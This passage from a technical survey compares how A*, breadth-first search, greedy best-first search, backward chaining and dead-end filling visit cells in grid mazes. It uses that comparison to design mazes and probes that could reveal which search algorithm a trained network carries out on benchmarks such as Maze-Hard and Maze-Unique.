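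Asai and Fukunaga compared five tie-breaking rules experimentally in 2016 and 2017: oldest first, newest first, random choice, high g and low g. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A∗ Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, analyses nine rules that combine a preference for low h, high h or neither with one of the first three rules above. He describes low h, followed by order of insertion or random choice, as common practice. His counts leave out the goal and assume that A* stops as soon as a goal ties for the lowest f in the frontier. On the open five-by-five grid, these conventions give 8 and 23 expansions instead of 9 and 25, so comparing published counts requires checking their stopping rules first.

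Fukunaga proves that none of the nine rules is uniformly better than another. In his construction, the start has edges to M + 1 nodes that all have the same f, and only one of them leads to the goal. A rule that picks this node first expands two nodes, and a rule that picks it last expands M + 2. A random choice expands 2 + M/2 on average. Because insertion order and h values can be set independently, he can build a graph that favours either rule in any pair.

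Even if A* breaks ties in f by preferring low h, that rule may not determine which nodes it visits. In one of Fukunaga's grids, a corridor leads from the start to the goal, and a second opening at the start leads into a dead-end area of 17 cells. The two entrances tie on both f and h. A* expands ten cells if it then picks the oldest node and 27 if it picks the newest. When Fukunaga transposes the grid and keeps the same neighbour order, picking the oldest expands 27 cells and picking the newest expands ten. Transposing a maze leaves its graph unchanged, so researchers can easily check for tie-breaking effects by running a reference algorithm on a maze and its transpose. Any difference in which graph nodes it visits comes from tie-breaking.

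The tie-breaking rule that matters most for comparisons with breadth-first search is a preference for low g among cells with equal f. The goal has h = 0, so it has the highest g of all the cells that share its f, and A* with this rule expands all the others first. Fukunaga proves that on a grid with the Manhattan distance, no other tie-breaking rule makes A* expand more cells. The rule therefore brings A*'s visited set as close to that of breadth-first search as any tie-breaking rule can.

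Ties also depend on exact arithmetic, which a trained network may not perform. Suppose a network multiplies the heuristic by a factor α. On the open grid, the ranking becomes

g + α(8 − g) = 8α + (1 − α)g.

If α is slightly below 1, this value rises with g and the network visits the cells layer by layer, but if α is slightly above 1, it falls with g and the network goes straight to the goal. Fukunaga proves more generally that, for weights below 1, every tie-breaking rule expands the same set of nodes if the heuristic is consistent and positive everywhere except at the goal. A network that underestimated the remaining distance by 1% would therefore look like breadth-first search on the open grid, even though it used a heuristic throughout.

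### Winding mazes

The heuristic can also lose its effect because the maze is difficult. In this maze, lines mark open passages:

```
    T-o
    | |
    o o
    | |
    o o
    | |
o-o-o o
    | |
    S G
```

The start S and the goal G are next to each other with a wall between them. The only route goes up one column and down the other and takes nine steps. A two-cell dead end branches off the route just above S. Its last cell is three steps from S and has a Manhattan distance of 4 to G, so its f is 7. A* has to visit this cell because 7 is less than the route's length of 9.

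A* also visits the cells in breadth-first order. The values of f in the first five layers are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and from the fifth layer onward the frontier holds only one cell at a time. The two algorithms have therefore visited the same cells after every layer, under any tie-breaking rule, and both finish by visiting all 12 cells.

Moving the goal to T shortens the path to four steps but makes the problem a better test, because the algorithms now visit different cells. Every cell between S and T has f = 4, and the two dead-end cells have f = 6 and f = 8. A* visits five cells and never enters the dead end. Breadth-first search visits seven, because both dead-end cells are closer to S than T is.

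The comparison depends on how many steps of the shortest path lead away from the goal. As the previous section showed, f exceeds the Manhattan distance from start to goal by twice the number of such steps on the way to a cell. A* must therefore expand every cell it can reach with fewer steps away from the goal than the shortest path contains. The route from S to G contains four, and every cell in the dead end can be reached with at most three, so A* expands the whole dead end. The route from S to T contains none, so A* expands no cell that requires a step away from the goal.

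Two widely used benchmarks, Maze-Hard and Maze-Unique, use 30-by-30 mazes, where the Manhattan distance between two cells is at most 58. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) reports average shortest-path lengths of 113.79 for Maze-Hard and 119.75 for Maze-Unique. A path of 114 steps includes at least 28 steps away from the goal, so A* with the Manhattan heuristic must expand every cell it can reach with 27 or fewer such steps. These include every cell within 55 steps of the start, because f, the steps taken plus the Manhattan distance to the goal, is at most 55 + 58 = 113 there. Breadth-first search visits those cells too, so the two algorithms can differ only on cells farther from the start. The number of cells on which they can differ depends on the maze's layout and can't be determined from the average path length.

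### Goals at the far end of the maze

If the goal is the only cell at the greatest distance from the start, breadth-first search expands every other cell before it. The final visited set is then the whole maze, so a probe that only knew which cells were open could score perfectly by labelling them all "visited". If several cells share the greatest distance, the tie-breaking rule may leave some of them out, but the set still contains every nearer cell.

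Backward chaining also visits the whole maze if no cell is farther from the goal than the start is, again apart from ties in the last layer. The forward and backward searches on the six-node maze in the background section both ended with all six nodes because S and G are three steps apart and no two nodes in that maze are farther apart. A* may still differ from both, because a cell in a remote corner can have an f above the path cost even though it is close enough to the start for breadth-first search to visit. States decoded before the end can also distinguish the forward search from the backward one, since each has covered a different part of the maze.

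### Perfect mazes and the output path

A perfect maze has only one path from start to goal that doesn't revisit a cell, so every correct solver returns the same path, and even greedy best-first search always returns the shortest one. Accuracy on such mazes therefore measures whether a network can solve them, but not which correct algorithm it uses.

Algorithms that return the same path can still visit different cells. In the 12-cell perfect maze above, with the goal at T, A* and breadth-first search return the same four-step path, but A* visits five cells and breadth-first search visits seven. A researcher working with perfect mazes therefore has to rely on the decoded state to tell the algorithms apart. Adding loops makes the output path informative again, but it often creates several shortest paths, and the training labels then have to favour one of them.

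### The labels of Maze-Hard

Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, each with a single labelled path, and the usual score counts only that path as correct. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports that breadth-first search reproduces every label in both sets if it considers neighbours in the order down, left, right, up. Hoover and colleagues found at least 512 shortest paths in every training maze they used for development. A solver that picked one of them uniformly at random would match the label in at most 0.2% of those mazes.

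Trained networks do far better than that. Chen and colleagues' recurrent model produced the labelled path in 87.4% of test mazes and some shortest path in 94.1%. About 93% of the shortest paths it found were the labelled ones, so it must have learned the preference for certain directions along with the task.

This preference is weak evidence that the model runs breadth-first search. Suppose we list each shortest path as a sequence of moves from the start and sort the sequences by their first move, then their second, and so on, with moves ordered down, left, right, up. Breadth-first search from the start, checking neighbours in that order, returns the path that sorts first. This happens because its queue holds the cells at each distance from the start in the order of their own first-sorted paths, and each cell's parent is the earliest cell in the queue that reaches it.

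A network with a field of distances from the goal can produce the same word without a queue. From the start, it repeatedly takes the first direction in the list that leads one step closer to the goal. This also works with the start and goal exchanged. Hoover and colleagues' solver uses its distance-like field similarly, with five learned weights, one for each direction and one for the cell itself, that let it favour some directions over others.

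The labels are not enough to identify the algorithm that produced them. Huang and colleagues trace the mazes to the code of Lehnert and colleagues, who logged runs of A*, and Hoover and colleagues mention "official A* targets" in a note on another model. A* with a suitable tie-breaking rule could have generated the same paths.

Huang and colleagues found that training on Maze-Hard stayed unstable even after extensive tuning. They attribute this to the labels, which they say mark one arbitrary path among many correct ones. The result of Chen and colleagues qualifies this explanation, because every label follows a fixed rule that a network can learn. But learning the rule is an extra task, and it may leave traces in the activations. If a probe recovers the order of cells within a layer, the network might keep a queue, or it might only have learned which path the labels mark. Training a second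 network on the same mazes with labels that follow a different neighbour order would help to separate these explanations. If the decoded order changes with the labels, it probably comes from them.

### What common training sets contain

| Training set | Construction | Shortest paths | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forkless mazes | At most two connections per cell | One | How a forward search ranks cells, except in the choice between arms at the start |
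| Randomised depth-first search | Trees that cover a small grid | One | Differences in the output path |
| The same, with added links | Each adjacent pair may gain a link, with probability 0.1 | One or more | Which errors are only a different choice among shortest paths |
| Maze-Hard | Obstacles on a 30 by 30 board | Usually many | A* against breadth-first search near the start; the source of direction preferences |
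| Maze-Unique | Perfect mazes on a 30 by 30 board | One | Differences in the output path; A* against breadth-first search near the start |

Ivanitskiy and colleagues used the first three sets. Randomised depth-first search builds a maze by moving from cell to cell at random, opening a passage each time, and backing up when it has no unvisited neighbour. This tends to produce long corridors with few forks, so even a maze with forks may leave a search with few real choices. On the mazes with added links, their larger model reproduced the reference path exactly in 70.7% of cases. They treat this as a lower bound because some of the other answers may be equally short.

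Huang and colleagues built Maze-Unique to remove the ambiguity of Maze-Hard. They generated perfect mazes, which have exactly one path between any two cells, then drew pairs of start and goal cells and kept those whose path length fell within a target range. Having only one path makes exact scoring fair, but it also means that all correct algorithms give the same output. Selecting long paths also makes the route more likely to wind and the goal more likely to lie near the far end of the maze, so these two sources of agreement between algorithms tend to occur together.

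Backward chaining and A* with a perfect heuristic visit the same nodes on directed trees, but this result doesn't apply to these sets because none of them has one-way links. It can apply to graph problems that list each link in only one direction.

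## Building a maze in which each algorithm visits different nodes

To tell search algorithms apart, a researcher has to build mazes for the purpose or select suitable ones from a large set, because nobody designed the common training sets for this. The mazes need discriminating nodes, which are cells that one reference algorithm must expand and another never expands, whatever the tie-breaking rule. If a probe reads such a cell correctly, the result rules out one of the two algorithms, even if they agree on every other cell.

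### What A* must expand

Suppose the heuristic is consistent. Let C* be the cost of the cheapest path from the start to the goal, and compute f(n) from the true lowest cost of getting from the start to n. A* then expands every reachable node whose f is below C* and no node whose f is above C*. The tie-breaking rule can change whether a node is expanded only if its f equals C*.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved the second half of this bound in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. They showed that with a consistent heuristic, f never decreases from one expansion to the next. A* selects the goal last, and the goal's f is C*, so no node expanded earlier can have a higher f.

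Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A∗*, give both halves and describe the nodes in the first half as "surely expanded". A* must expand each such node n because f(n) is below C* and f never falls along a path, so every node on the cheapest path from the start to n also has an f below C*. As in the proof that A* returns a cheapest path, the frontier always contains some node of this path until A* expands n. That node has a lower f than the goal, so A* can't expand the goal before n.

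The nodes that A* must expand are poor evidence that a network runs A*. Dechter and Pearl prove that every algorithm in a wide class must expand them too, as long as it returns a cheapest path whenever the heuristic is admissible. Suppose such an algorithm skips a node n with f(n) below C*. We can then add a second goal, linked to n at a cost slightly above h(n), small enough that the heuristic stays consistent and the new path costs less than C*. Because the algorithm never expands n, it doesn't find the link and still returns a path of cost C*, which is no longer the cheapest. Breadth-first search belongs to this class on mazes with unit steps, so evidence for A* against breadth-first search has to come from nodes that A* does not expand.

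The theorem covers only algorithms that begin at the start, so it excludes backward chaining and bidirectional search. Holte and Zilles (2019), in *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A∗*, add a restriction that others had pointed out two years earlier: the algorithm must be deterministic and must learn about the graph only by expanding nodes. They also give a counterexample to a different 1985 result, about heuristics that are admissible but inconsistent, but the bound on A* still holds, and they prove a more general version of its first half. A grid network, however, receives the whole maze at once, so it doesn't have to process the must-expand nodes. If a probe shows that it skips one, the network isn't running A*, though it may still return shortest paths.

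Nodes with f equal to C* deserve more attention on grids than the theory suggests. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael expected ties at this value to occur mostly near the end of a search. Dechter and Pearl set aside as "pathological" the instances where every optimal path contains a node, other than the goal, at which the heuristic is exactly right. With the Manhattan distance, every grid maze is pathological, because the cell before the goal on a shortest path is one step away and has h = 1. Each step on a grid changes f by either 0 or 2, so any cell whose f differs from C* differs by at least 2, which leaves some room for an imprecise heuristic.

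### Finding discriminating nodes

Dechter and Pearl extend the bound to any search that always expands the lowest-ranked node in its frontier, provided the ranks meet a mild condition that all the searches here satisfy. Each path from the start to the goal has a highest rank, and R is the smallest of these. The search expands every node it can reach through nodes ranked below R and never expands a node ranked above R.

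Breadth-first search ranks nodes by their distance from the start, so R is the length of the shortest path. For A* with a consistent heuristic, R is C*. Greedy best-first search ranks nodes by h alone, so R is the farthest the search must go from the goal, in Manhattan distance, to reach it. Backward chaining follows the breadth-first rule with the start and goal exchanged.

On a maze with unit steps, f is never smaller than g, so breadth-first search must expand every cell that A* must. The cells that distinguish the two are closer to the start than the goal is but have an f above C*. A dead end that leads away from the goal provides such cells. It also distinguishes breadth-first search from greedy best-first search if its cells have an h above greedy search's R.

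Separating A* from greedy best-first search requires a different dead end, one that heads towards the goal and then winds around near it. Its far cells have a low h, so greedy search keeps expanding them, but their g grows until f exceeds C* and A* stops. Conversely, if the route is long but never gets farther from the goal than the start, a short stub leading away from the start can have an f below C* and an h above R. A* must then expand the stub's first cell, which greedy search never expands.

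Branches at the start of a maze separate forward from backward search. If a dead end leaves the path of a perfect maze k steps from the start, and the path has length L, then the cell j steps into the dead end is k + j steps from the start and L − k + j steps from the goal. Breadth-first search must expand that cell if j is less than L − k, and backward chaining must expand it if j is less than k. At the start, k is zero, so breadth-first search must enter the dead end and backward chaining never does. A branch at the goal has the opposite effect. A dead end at the exact middle of the path contains no nodes that distinguish the two algorithms, however long it is.

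### A maze with 24 open cells

The following maze combines these features. Dots are walls, and two open cells that touch along a side are connected.

```
 y
 2   .   .   .   .   .   P2  P3  P4  P5  P6  .   .   .
 1   .   .   .   .   .   P1  .   .   .   P7  .   .   .
 0   A5  A4  A3  A2  A1  S   T1  T2  .   G   B1  B2  B3
-1   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   T3  .   .   .   .   .
-2   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   T4  T5  T6  T7  .   .
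 x   -5  -4  -3  -2  -1  0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
```

The start S is at (0, 0) and the goal G is at (4, 0). The only route between them runs through P1 to P7 and takes eight steps, so C* = 8. The T, A and B cells each form a dead end. The T branch initially leads towards the goal, the A branch leads away from it, and the B branch lies beyond it. The maze has no loops.

| Cells | Steps from start (g) | Manhattan distance to goal (h) | f = g + h | Steps from goal |
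|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| P1 to P7 | 1 to 7 | 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7 to 1 |
| G | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| T1 to T7 | 1 to 7 | 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 6, 8, 8, 8, 10 | 9 to 15 |
| A1 to A5 | 1 to 5 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 9 to 13 |
| B1 to B3 | 9 to 11 | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 12, 14 | 1 to 3 |

The next table lists the cells each algorithm expands. When cells have equal f, A* expands the one with the lowest h first. Semicolons separate the layers of the two breadth-first searches, which can expand the cells within a layer in any order.

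| Algorithm | Order of expansion | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | S; P1, T1, A1; P2, T2, A2; P3, T3, A3; P4, T4, A4; P5, T5, A5; P6, T6; P7, T7; G | 21 |
| A* | S, T1, T2, T3, then P1 and A1 in either order, T4, T5, T6, possibly A2, P2 to P7, G | 16 or 17 |
| Greedy best-first search | S, T1 to T7, then P1 and A1 in either order, possibly A2, P2 to P7, G | 17 or 18 |
| Backward chaining | G; P7, B1; P6, B2; P5, B3; P4; P3; P2; P1; S | 12 |

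Breadth-first search expands every cell except the B cells, which are farther from the start than the goal is. G is the only cell in its layer, so the total doesn't depend on how ties are broken. Backward chaining's total doesn't depend on ties either, because S is the only cell in its last layer. It stops before it enters the T or A cells.

A* has to expand 13 cells. Six of them (S, T1, T2, T3, P1 and A1) have an f below 8. The other seven (P2 to P7 and G) have an f of 8, but A* has to expand them because no other route exists. T4, T5, T6 and A2 also have an f of 8, and whether A* expands them depends on how it breaks ties. With the preference for low h, it expands T4 to T6, since T4 has an h of 4 and P2 has an h of 6. A2 and P2 tie on both f and h, so whether A* expands A2 depends on a further rule. Without the preference for low h, the total can be anything from 13 to 17.

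For greedy best-first search, R is 6, because the route passes through P2. The search must therefore expand P1, A1 and all the T cells, whose h values are at most 5. It never expands A3, A4 or A5, whose h values are at least 7. A2 has an h value of 6, equal to R.

The next table lists the discriminating nodes for each pair, counting only those that hold under every tie-breaking rule.

| Pair | Only the first must expand | Only the second must expand |
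|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, A* | T7, A3 to A5 | – |
| Breadth-first search, greedy | A3 to A5 | – |
| Breadth-first search, backward chaining | T1 to T7, A1 to A5 | B1 to B3 |
| A*, greedy | – | T7 |
| A*, backward chaining | T1 to T3, A1 | B1 to B3 |
| Greedy, backward chaining | T1 to T7, A1 | B1 to B3 |

T3 and A3 are both three steps from the start, so breadth-first search expands them in the same layer, but A* must expand T3 and never expands A3. If a network treats the two cells differently, it is using something other than their distance from the start. That could be a learned preference for certain directions. Rotating and reflecting the maze would show whether it is.

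A* and greedy best-first search end with almost the same visited set. If both make the same choice at A2, the sets differ only in T7, and a single cell is easy to misread. Their order of expansion differs much more. P1 joins the frontier at the first expansion with an f of 6, and T4 has an f of 8, so A* expands P1 before T4 under any tie-breaking rule. Greedy search expands all seven T cells before P1, because P1 has an h of 5 and no T cell has an h above 4. If the decoded visited set at some step contains P1 but not T4, the network isn't running greedy search. If it contains T4 but not P1, the network isn't running A*. Neither conclusion depends on the alignment, because the excluded algorithm never produces such a set. However, if the network covers many expansions between two readings, neither set might appear, and only T7 would then distinguish the algorithms.

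Unlike the open grid in the previous section, this maze also tolerates errors in the heuristic. A search that ranks cells by g + αh skips T7 for every α between 1/3 and 5/3. If α is at most 1, the highest rank on the route is 8, at the goal, and T7's rank of 7 + 3α exceeds 8 once α is above 1/3. If α is greater than 1, the highest rank on the route is 2 + 6α, at P2, and T7's rank stays higher until α reaches 5/3. Above 5/3, the search enters T7, as greedy search does.

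### Graphs that are not mazes

A general graph can separate several quantities that are tied together in a maze, such as the number of edges on a path and the path's cost. In the earlier example with unequal edge costs, breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm expanded nodes in different orders. In a slightly larger graph, they also visit different nodes. The start node of this graph has three exits. The first leads through a node X to the goal, with two edges of cost 5 each. The second leads into a chain of four nodes, C1 to C4, with edges of cost 1. The third is a single edge of cost 20 to a node E.

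Dijkstra's algorithm must expand all four nodes of the chain because their costs, 1 to 4, are below the solution cost of 10. It never expands E. Breadth-first search must expand E, which is one edge from the start, but never expands C3 or C4, which are more edges from the start than the goal is. Each algorithm therefore must expand at least one node that the other never expands.

A researcher can also make the graph branch more from one end than from the other. One example is a directed tree in which every node has three children, with the start at the root and the goal four edges below it. Breadth-first search must expand the 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 nodes above the goal's layer and then the goal, while backward chaining expands five nodes. If the researcher reverses every edge and swaps the start and goal, breadth-first search expands five nodes and backward chaining at least 41. Testing a network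 on both graphs can also reveal whether it searches from whichever end branches less, since such a network would visit few nodes in both.

The heuristic is harder to separate from distance, because the two are related on any grid. On a general graph, a researcher can attach a number to each node and supply it as part of the input. One way to make these numbers a consistent heuristic is to draw a random value u(m) ≥ 0 for every node, set u to zero at the goal, and compute

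h(n) = the minimum over all nodes m of u(m) + d(n, m),

where d(n, m) is the cost of the cheapest path from n to m. Moving from n to a neighbour can't reduce this minimum by more than the cost of the edge, so h is consistent. The same graph with two different sets of random values then gives two problems on which breadth-first search visits the same nodes and A* generally doesn't. The separation is incomplete, because a consistent h can never exceed the true distance to the goal. The network also needs training on problems where the numbers help, or it may simply ignore them.

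Many graph tasks supply no heuristic. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, train small transformers on lists of statements, each describing one directed link. The question gives a root node and two candidate nodes, and the model has to identify which candidate the root can reach. Node labels are random, so they carry no information about distance, and A* with a distance estimate isn't a serious contender. That leaves forward propagation from the root and backward tracing from the candidates to compare, so the main design choice is the branching at each end.

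### Choosing instances automatically

Hand-built mazes are small, and a researcher may want hundreds of different ones. Statisticians have a theory for a similar problem, choosing measurements to distinguish rival models. *Robust Discrimination Designs* describes a sequential method that Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965. After each round of observations, the experimenter refits both models and takes the next observation where their predictions differ most.

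Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion in 1975 for planning all the observations in advance. Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, write it as

T(ξ) = inf over θ of ∫ (η₀(x) − η₁(θ, x))² dξ(x).

In this formula, x is an experimental setting, and the plan ξ gives the share of observations to take at each setting. The model η₀ is assumed to be true, and η₁ is a rival with adjustable parameters θ. For each plan, the experimenter adjusts θ to fit the rival to η₀ as closely as possible, then measures the remaining error. The best plan makes this error largest.

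For search algorithms, x is a maze and η₀ is the sequence of visited sets that one algorithm produces. The rival's adjustable parameters are its tie-breaking rule and its alignment. Because the rival must use the same tie-breaking rule on every maze, a set of mazes can rule out a rival that no single maze could. For example, if a network visited only ten cells on both Fukunaga's grid with a dead-end area and its transpose, picking the oldest node would explain one result and picking the newest would explain the other, but neither rule would explain both.

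The criterion requires the experimenter to assume that one model is true, an asymmetry that Harman and Müller also point out. With two search algorithms, a researcher can compute the score both ways and keep the smaller value. *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (2013) treats the case of several rivals with none chosen in advance as the one to test. A simple version of that idea for mazes is to count the discriminating nodes for every pair of algorithms and take the smallest count as the score. A program can then improve a maze by small changes:

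```
M = a perfect maze from the training generator
repeat many times:
    N = M with one wall opened and another closed
    if N is a perfect maze and score(N) >= score(M): M = N
```

The 24-cell maze scores only 1, because only T7 separates A* from greedy search. Extending that dead end to (6, −2) and (7, −2) would raise the score to 3. The two new cells have h values of 4 and 5, both below greedy search's R of 6, and f values of 12 and 14. A third cell would not raise the score further, because its h of 6 would tie with P2. A small drawback of the extension is that breadth-first search's total would then depend on ties, because (6, −2) is as far from the start as the goal is.

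Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, apply the same approach to neural networks as models of human vision. To compare networks A and B, they look for an image that A confidently classifies as one digit and B as another. Each network gives a separate probability p for every digit, so the score has to check four conditions:

c(x) = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }.

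The minimum is high only if network A detects a 7 and no 3 while network B detects a 3 and no 7. The procedure starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score, accepting an image at 0.75 or above. Whatever people report seeing in that image, at least one of the two networks has made a wrong prediction. Ordinary test images rarely have this effect, because two accurate networks agree on nearly all of them.

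Golan and colleagues would ideally choose the image expected to most reduce their uncertainty about which model is correct, but they found this too difficult for deep networks without strong assumptions. Choosing a maze to distinguish reference algorithms is easier, because a program can compute exactly which nodes each one visits. If a probe mislabels 5% of nodes, reading one node that only one of two algorithms visits changes the odds between them by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Four such readings that favour the same algorithm would change the odds by a factor of about 130,000 if the errors were independent. Errors on neighbouring cells are probably correlated, so it is safer to spread these nodes over several dead ends than to lengthen one dead end.

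A search for an instance that separates two algorithms can fail because none exists. No maze separates breadth-first search from a distance field cut at the matching step, and two digit classifiers that label every image the same way have no controversial image. But a failed search doesn't prove that two algorithms are equivalent, because the program may have missed an instance that separates them.

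### When the maze is unlike the training mazes

A maze built to separate algorithms may differ so much from the training mazes that the network behaves differently on it. The 24-cell maze has long dead ends, large blocks of wall and a start with three exits. The network that Knutson and colleagues tested became much less accurate once the start could have more than one open neighbour, and branches at the start are what make forward and backward search visit different nodes.

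Cheng and Zhang found that a model's performance on familiar problems can be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones. They trained five variants of one transformer on questions whose answers lay three to six links from the root. Four variants, including one that wrote out its reasoning before answering, reached high accuracy in that range. On questions of seven to twelve links, the variants' results diverged, and the one that wrote out its reasoning did worst.

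Golan and colleagues see unfamiliar stimuli as an advantage because they reveal the assumptions a model uses to generalise. In their experiment with handwritten digits, a model that learns what each digit looks like predicted people's judgements best across the full set of 720 controversial and 100 ordinary images, but networks trained only to classify did better on the ordinary images alone. They concluded that none of the models matched the process behind the human responses. Similarly, a network might fit A* on ordinary mazes with enough discriminating nodes but fit breadth-first search on specially built ones. Neither algorithm would then describe the network on both kinds of maze, so a claim about its algorithm would have to specify the kind.

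One remedy is to select test mazes from the training generator's output. The researcher generates many mazes, runs the reference algorithms on all of them, and tests the network on those with the largest number of discriminating nodes. Selection is more promising for mazes than for images, because two algorithms that return the same path can still visit different cells, whereas accurate image classifiers give the same correct answers on ordinary images. However, the selected mazes are unusual for the training distribution, with longer dead ends than average. Some generators also produce no suitable mazes. For example, a generator of forkless mazes never produces a cell beyond a fork.

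Another remedy is to compare pairs of instances that differ as little as possible. Cheng and Zhang swapped the destinations of two links, one on the chain to the correct answer and one on a matching false chain. This reversed the answer but kept the node labels, the statement order and the number of links at every node. A researcher could build a maze with two dead ends of equal length at the start, one leading towards the goal and one away from it, then make a second maze by moving the goal to the other side. If the network's response changes with the goal's position, the strangeness of the maze is an unlikely explanation, since both mazes are about equally strange.

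Such pairs also reveal shortcuts. Cheng and Zhang tried to remove all superficial cues from their graphs, but correct candidates still tended to have fewer incoming links than incorrect ones. When they reversed that difference without changing the answer, the accuracy of two variants changed sharply. A program that selects mazes for their discriminating nodes could introduce a similar cue. For instance, if the dead end towards the goal is always longer than the one away from it, a network might respond to the length of the dead ends and appear to use a heuristic.

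The researcher can also train the network further on mazes like the test mazes, with only the correct paths as labels. In a perfect maze, these labels don't favour any search algorithm. But the extra training changes the weights, so the result may not hold for the original network.

For any set of mazes, the researcher first checks whether the network still solves them, then whether a probe can still read something known, such as the positions of the walls. Without these checks, a probe's failure on an unfamiliar maze could be mistaken for a change in the network's algorithm. If both checks pass, a sudden change is less likely, but the network could still be finding the same path in a different way. To help locate any such change, the researcher could start with ordinary mazes and lengthen the dead ends one cell at a time.

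A network trained on a known algorithm provides another check. Lehnert and colleagues trained some of their models on logs of A* with the Manhattan distance as the heuristic, a fixed tie-breaking rule and a fixed order of neighbours, so each maze has exactly one correct log. A researcher could give such a model the 24-cell maze, in the format it was trained on, and check its log to see whether it expands A3 or T7. If it expands either cell, even a network trained to imitate A* departs from the algorithm on this maze, and a similar departure in another network would be weak evidence of how that network solves ordinary mazes. The check is only indirect for grid networks, which write no logs and may respond differently to an unfamiliar layout.

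## What each algorithm does at a dead end

A3 and T7, the two cells in that check, both lie in dead ends. In a perfect maze, every search that finds the goal must expand the whole path between start and goal, so the final visited sets of two algorithms can differ only in dead ends. The algorithms also leave a dead end in different ways, and a probe that reads the state at several steps can detect that difference even when the final sets agree.

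### What counts as a dead end

In a maze, a dead-end cell is an open cell that links to only one other cell. O'Reilly's *Counting Dead Ends*, an excerpt from a programming book on mazes, uses this definition to compare maze generators. For a solver, the start and the goal don't count as dead ends, even if they link to only one other cell. A dead-end branch consists of a dead-end cell, called its tip, and the cells that lead only to that tip. The tips of the 24-cell maze are T7, A5 and B3.

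This definition misses some useless passages in mazes with loops. For example, a passage may lead only to a ring of cells. Anyone who enters has to come out the same way, but every cell in the passage and ring has at least two neighbours.

In a directed graph, whether a node is a dead end depends on the direction of the search. For a forward search, a dead end is a node from which no path leads to the goal, such as a node without outgoing edges. For backward chaining, it is a node that no path from the start reaches. In a directed tree whose edges point away from the root, a forward search from the root can hit a dead end at every leaf except the goal, while backward chaining meets none. The forward definition would identify no dead ends in an ordinary maze, because every cell has a path to the goal if the solver can turn around.

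A search may also leave a branch only because another one ranks higher. On the 24-cell maze, A* can expand A1, leave A2 in the frontier and finish without reaching the tip of that branch. Greedy best-first search leaves P1 in the frontier while it expands all seven T cells, although P1 lies on the only route to the goal. If a network stops extending a branch, a researcher can test why by lengthening the branch at its tip and running the network again. A network that turns back at the tip will now go further, but one that ranks cells as A* does will stop at the same cell.

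### One branch under each procedure

In the T branch, breadth-first search expands T1 in layer 1, T2 in layer 2 and so on up to T7 in layer 7, one layer before the goal. Expanding T7 adds nothing to the frontier, because its only neighbour, T6, is already in the visited set. The branch then has no cells left in the frontier, but all seven stay in the visited set and the search undoes nothing. The frontier shrinks by one cell when a branch ends. It holds three cells after each of layers 0 to 4, two after layers 5 and 6, and one after layer 7.

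A*, breaking ties in favour of low h, expands T1, T2 and T3, then leaves the branch for P1 and A1, which have a lower f than T4. It returns to expand T4, T5 and T6, but T7 stays in the frontier until the search ends. A* therefore leaves the branch twice, both times before it reaches the tip.

Greedy best-first search ranks every T cell ahead of the other exits from S, so it expands the whole branch before leaving it. After T7, it may continue with P1, which is eight steps away through the maze.

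Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before it tries another, so whether it enters the T branch depends on the order in which it considers neighbours. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) built this search by hand into a neural cellular automaton, a grid network that repeatedly applies one local rule to every cell. One channel marks the route covered so far, and another, the "pebble", marks the current position. When the pebble has no free neighbour, it jumps to the cell most recently added to a stack of untried ones.

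Their neighbour order is down, right, up, left. On the 24-cell maze, that order would take the search through S, T1 to T7, P1 to P7 and G, jumping straight from T7 to P1. Greedy search follows the same sequence, except that it must also expand A1. Other versions of depth-first search keep the current path and step back along it, removing T7, then T6, and so on until only S is left.

Backward chaining never enters the T and A branches, because both start at S, where the search stops. But it follows the B branch, which starts at G, and expands the tip B3 in layer 3.

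Dead-end filling begins with the whole maze open. In the first round it closes T7, A5 and B3. T6, A4 and B2 then have only one open neighbour each, so they close in the second round. The whole B branch is closed after three rounds and the A branch after five. T1 closes in the seventh round, which leaves the nine cells of the path. Within the T branch, the cells close in the reverse of the breadth-first order. The round in which a cell closes depends only on how many cells lie between it and the farthest tip behind it, not on its distance from the start or the goal.

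The next table lists what a perfect probe would show in the T branch. For A*, it assumes the same tie-breaking rule as above.

| Decoded record | Is T7 ever marked? | Do marks disappear? | Order within the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited set of breadth-first search | Yes, in layer 7 | No | T1 to T7 |
| Frontier of breadth-first search | Yes, after layer 6 | Yes | One mark moves from T1 to T7 |
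| Visited set of A* | No | No | T1 to T3, then T4 to T6 after a pause |
| Visited set of greedy search | Yes | No | T1 to T7, all before P1 |
| Current path of depth-first search | Yes, if it enters the branch | Yes | Appear from T1 to T7, disappear from T7 to T1 |
| Visited set of backward chaining | No | No marks appear | – |
| Open cells in dead-end filling | Yes, from the beginning | Yes | Disappear from T7 to T1 |

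### What a disappearing mark means

The visited set only grows in breadth-first search and in A* with a consistent heuristic. With an inconsistent heuristic, A* may remove a node from the visited set when it finds a shorter route to it, but this can't happen in a perfect maze, where each cell has only one route from the start. So if a probe marks T5 at one step but not at a later one, and decoding error doesn't explain the change, the marks don't represent the visited set of breadth-first search or A*. They could represent a frontier, a plan, the current path of a depth-first search, or the cells that dead-end filling has yet to close.

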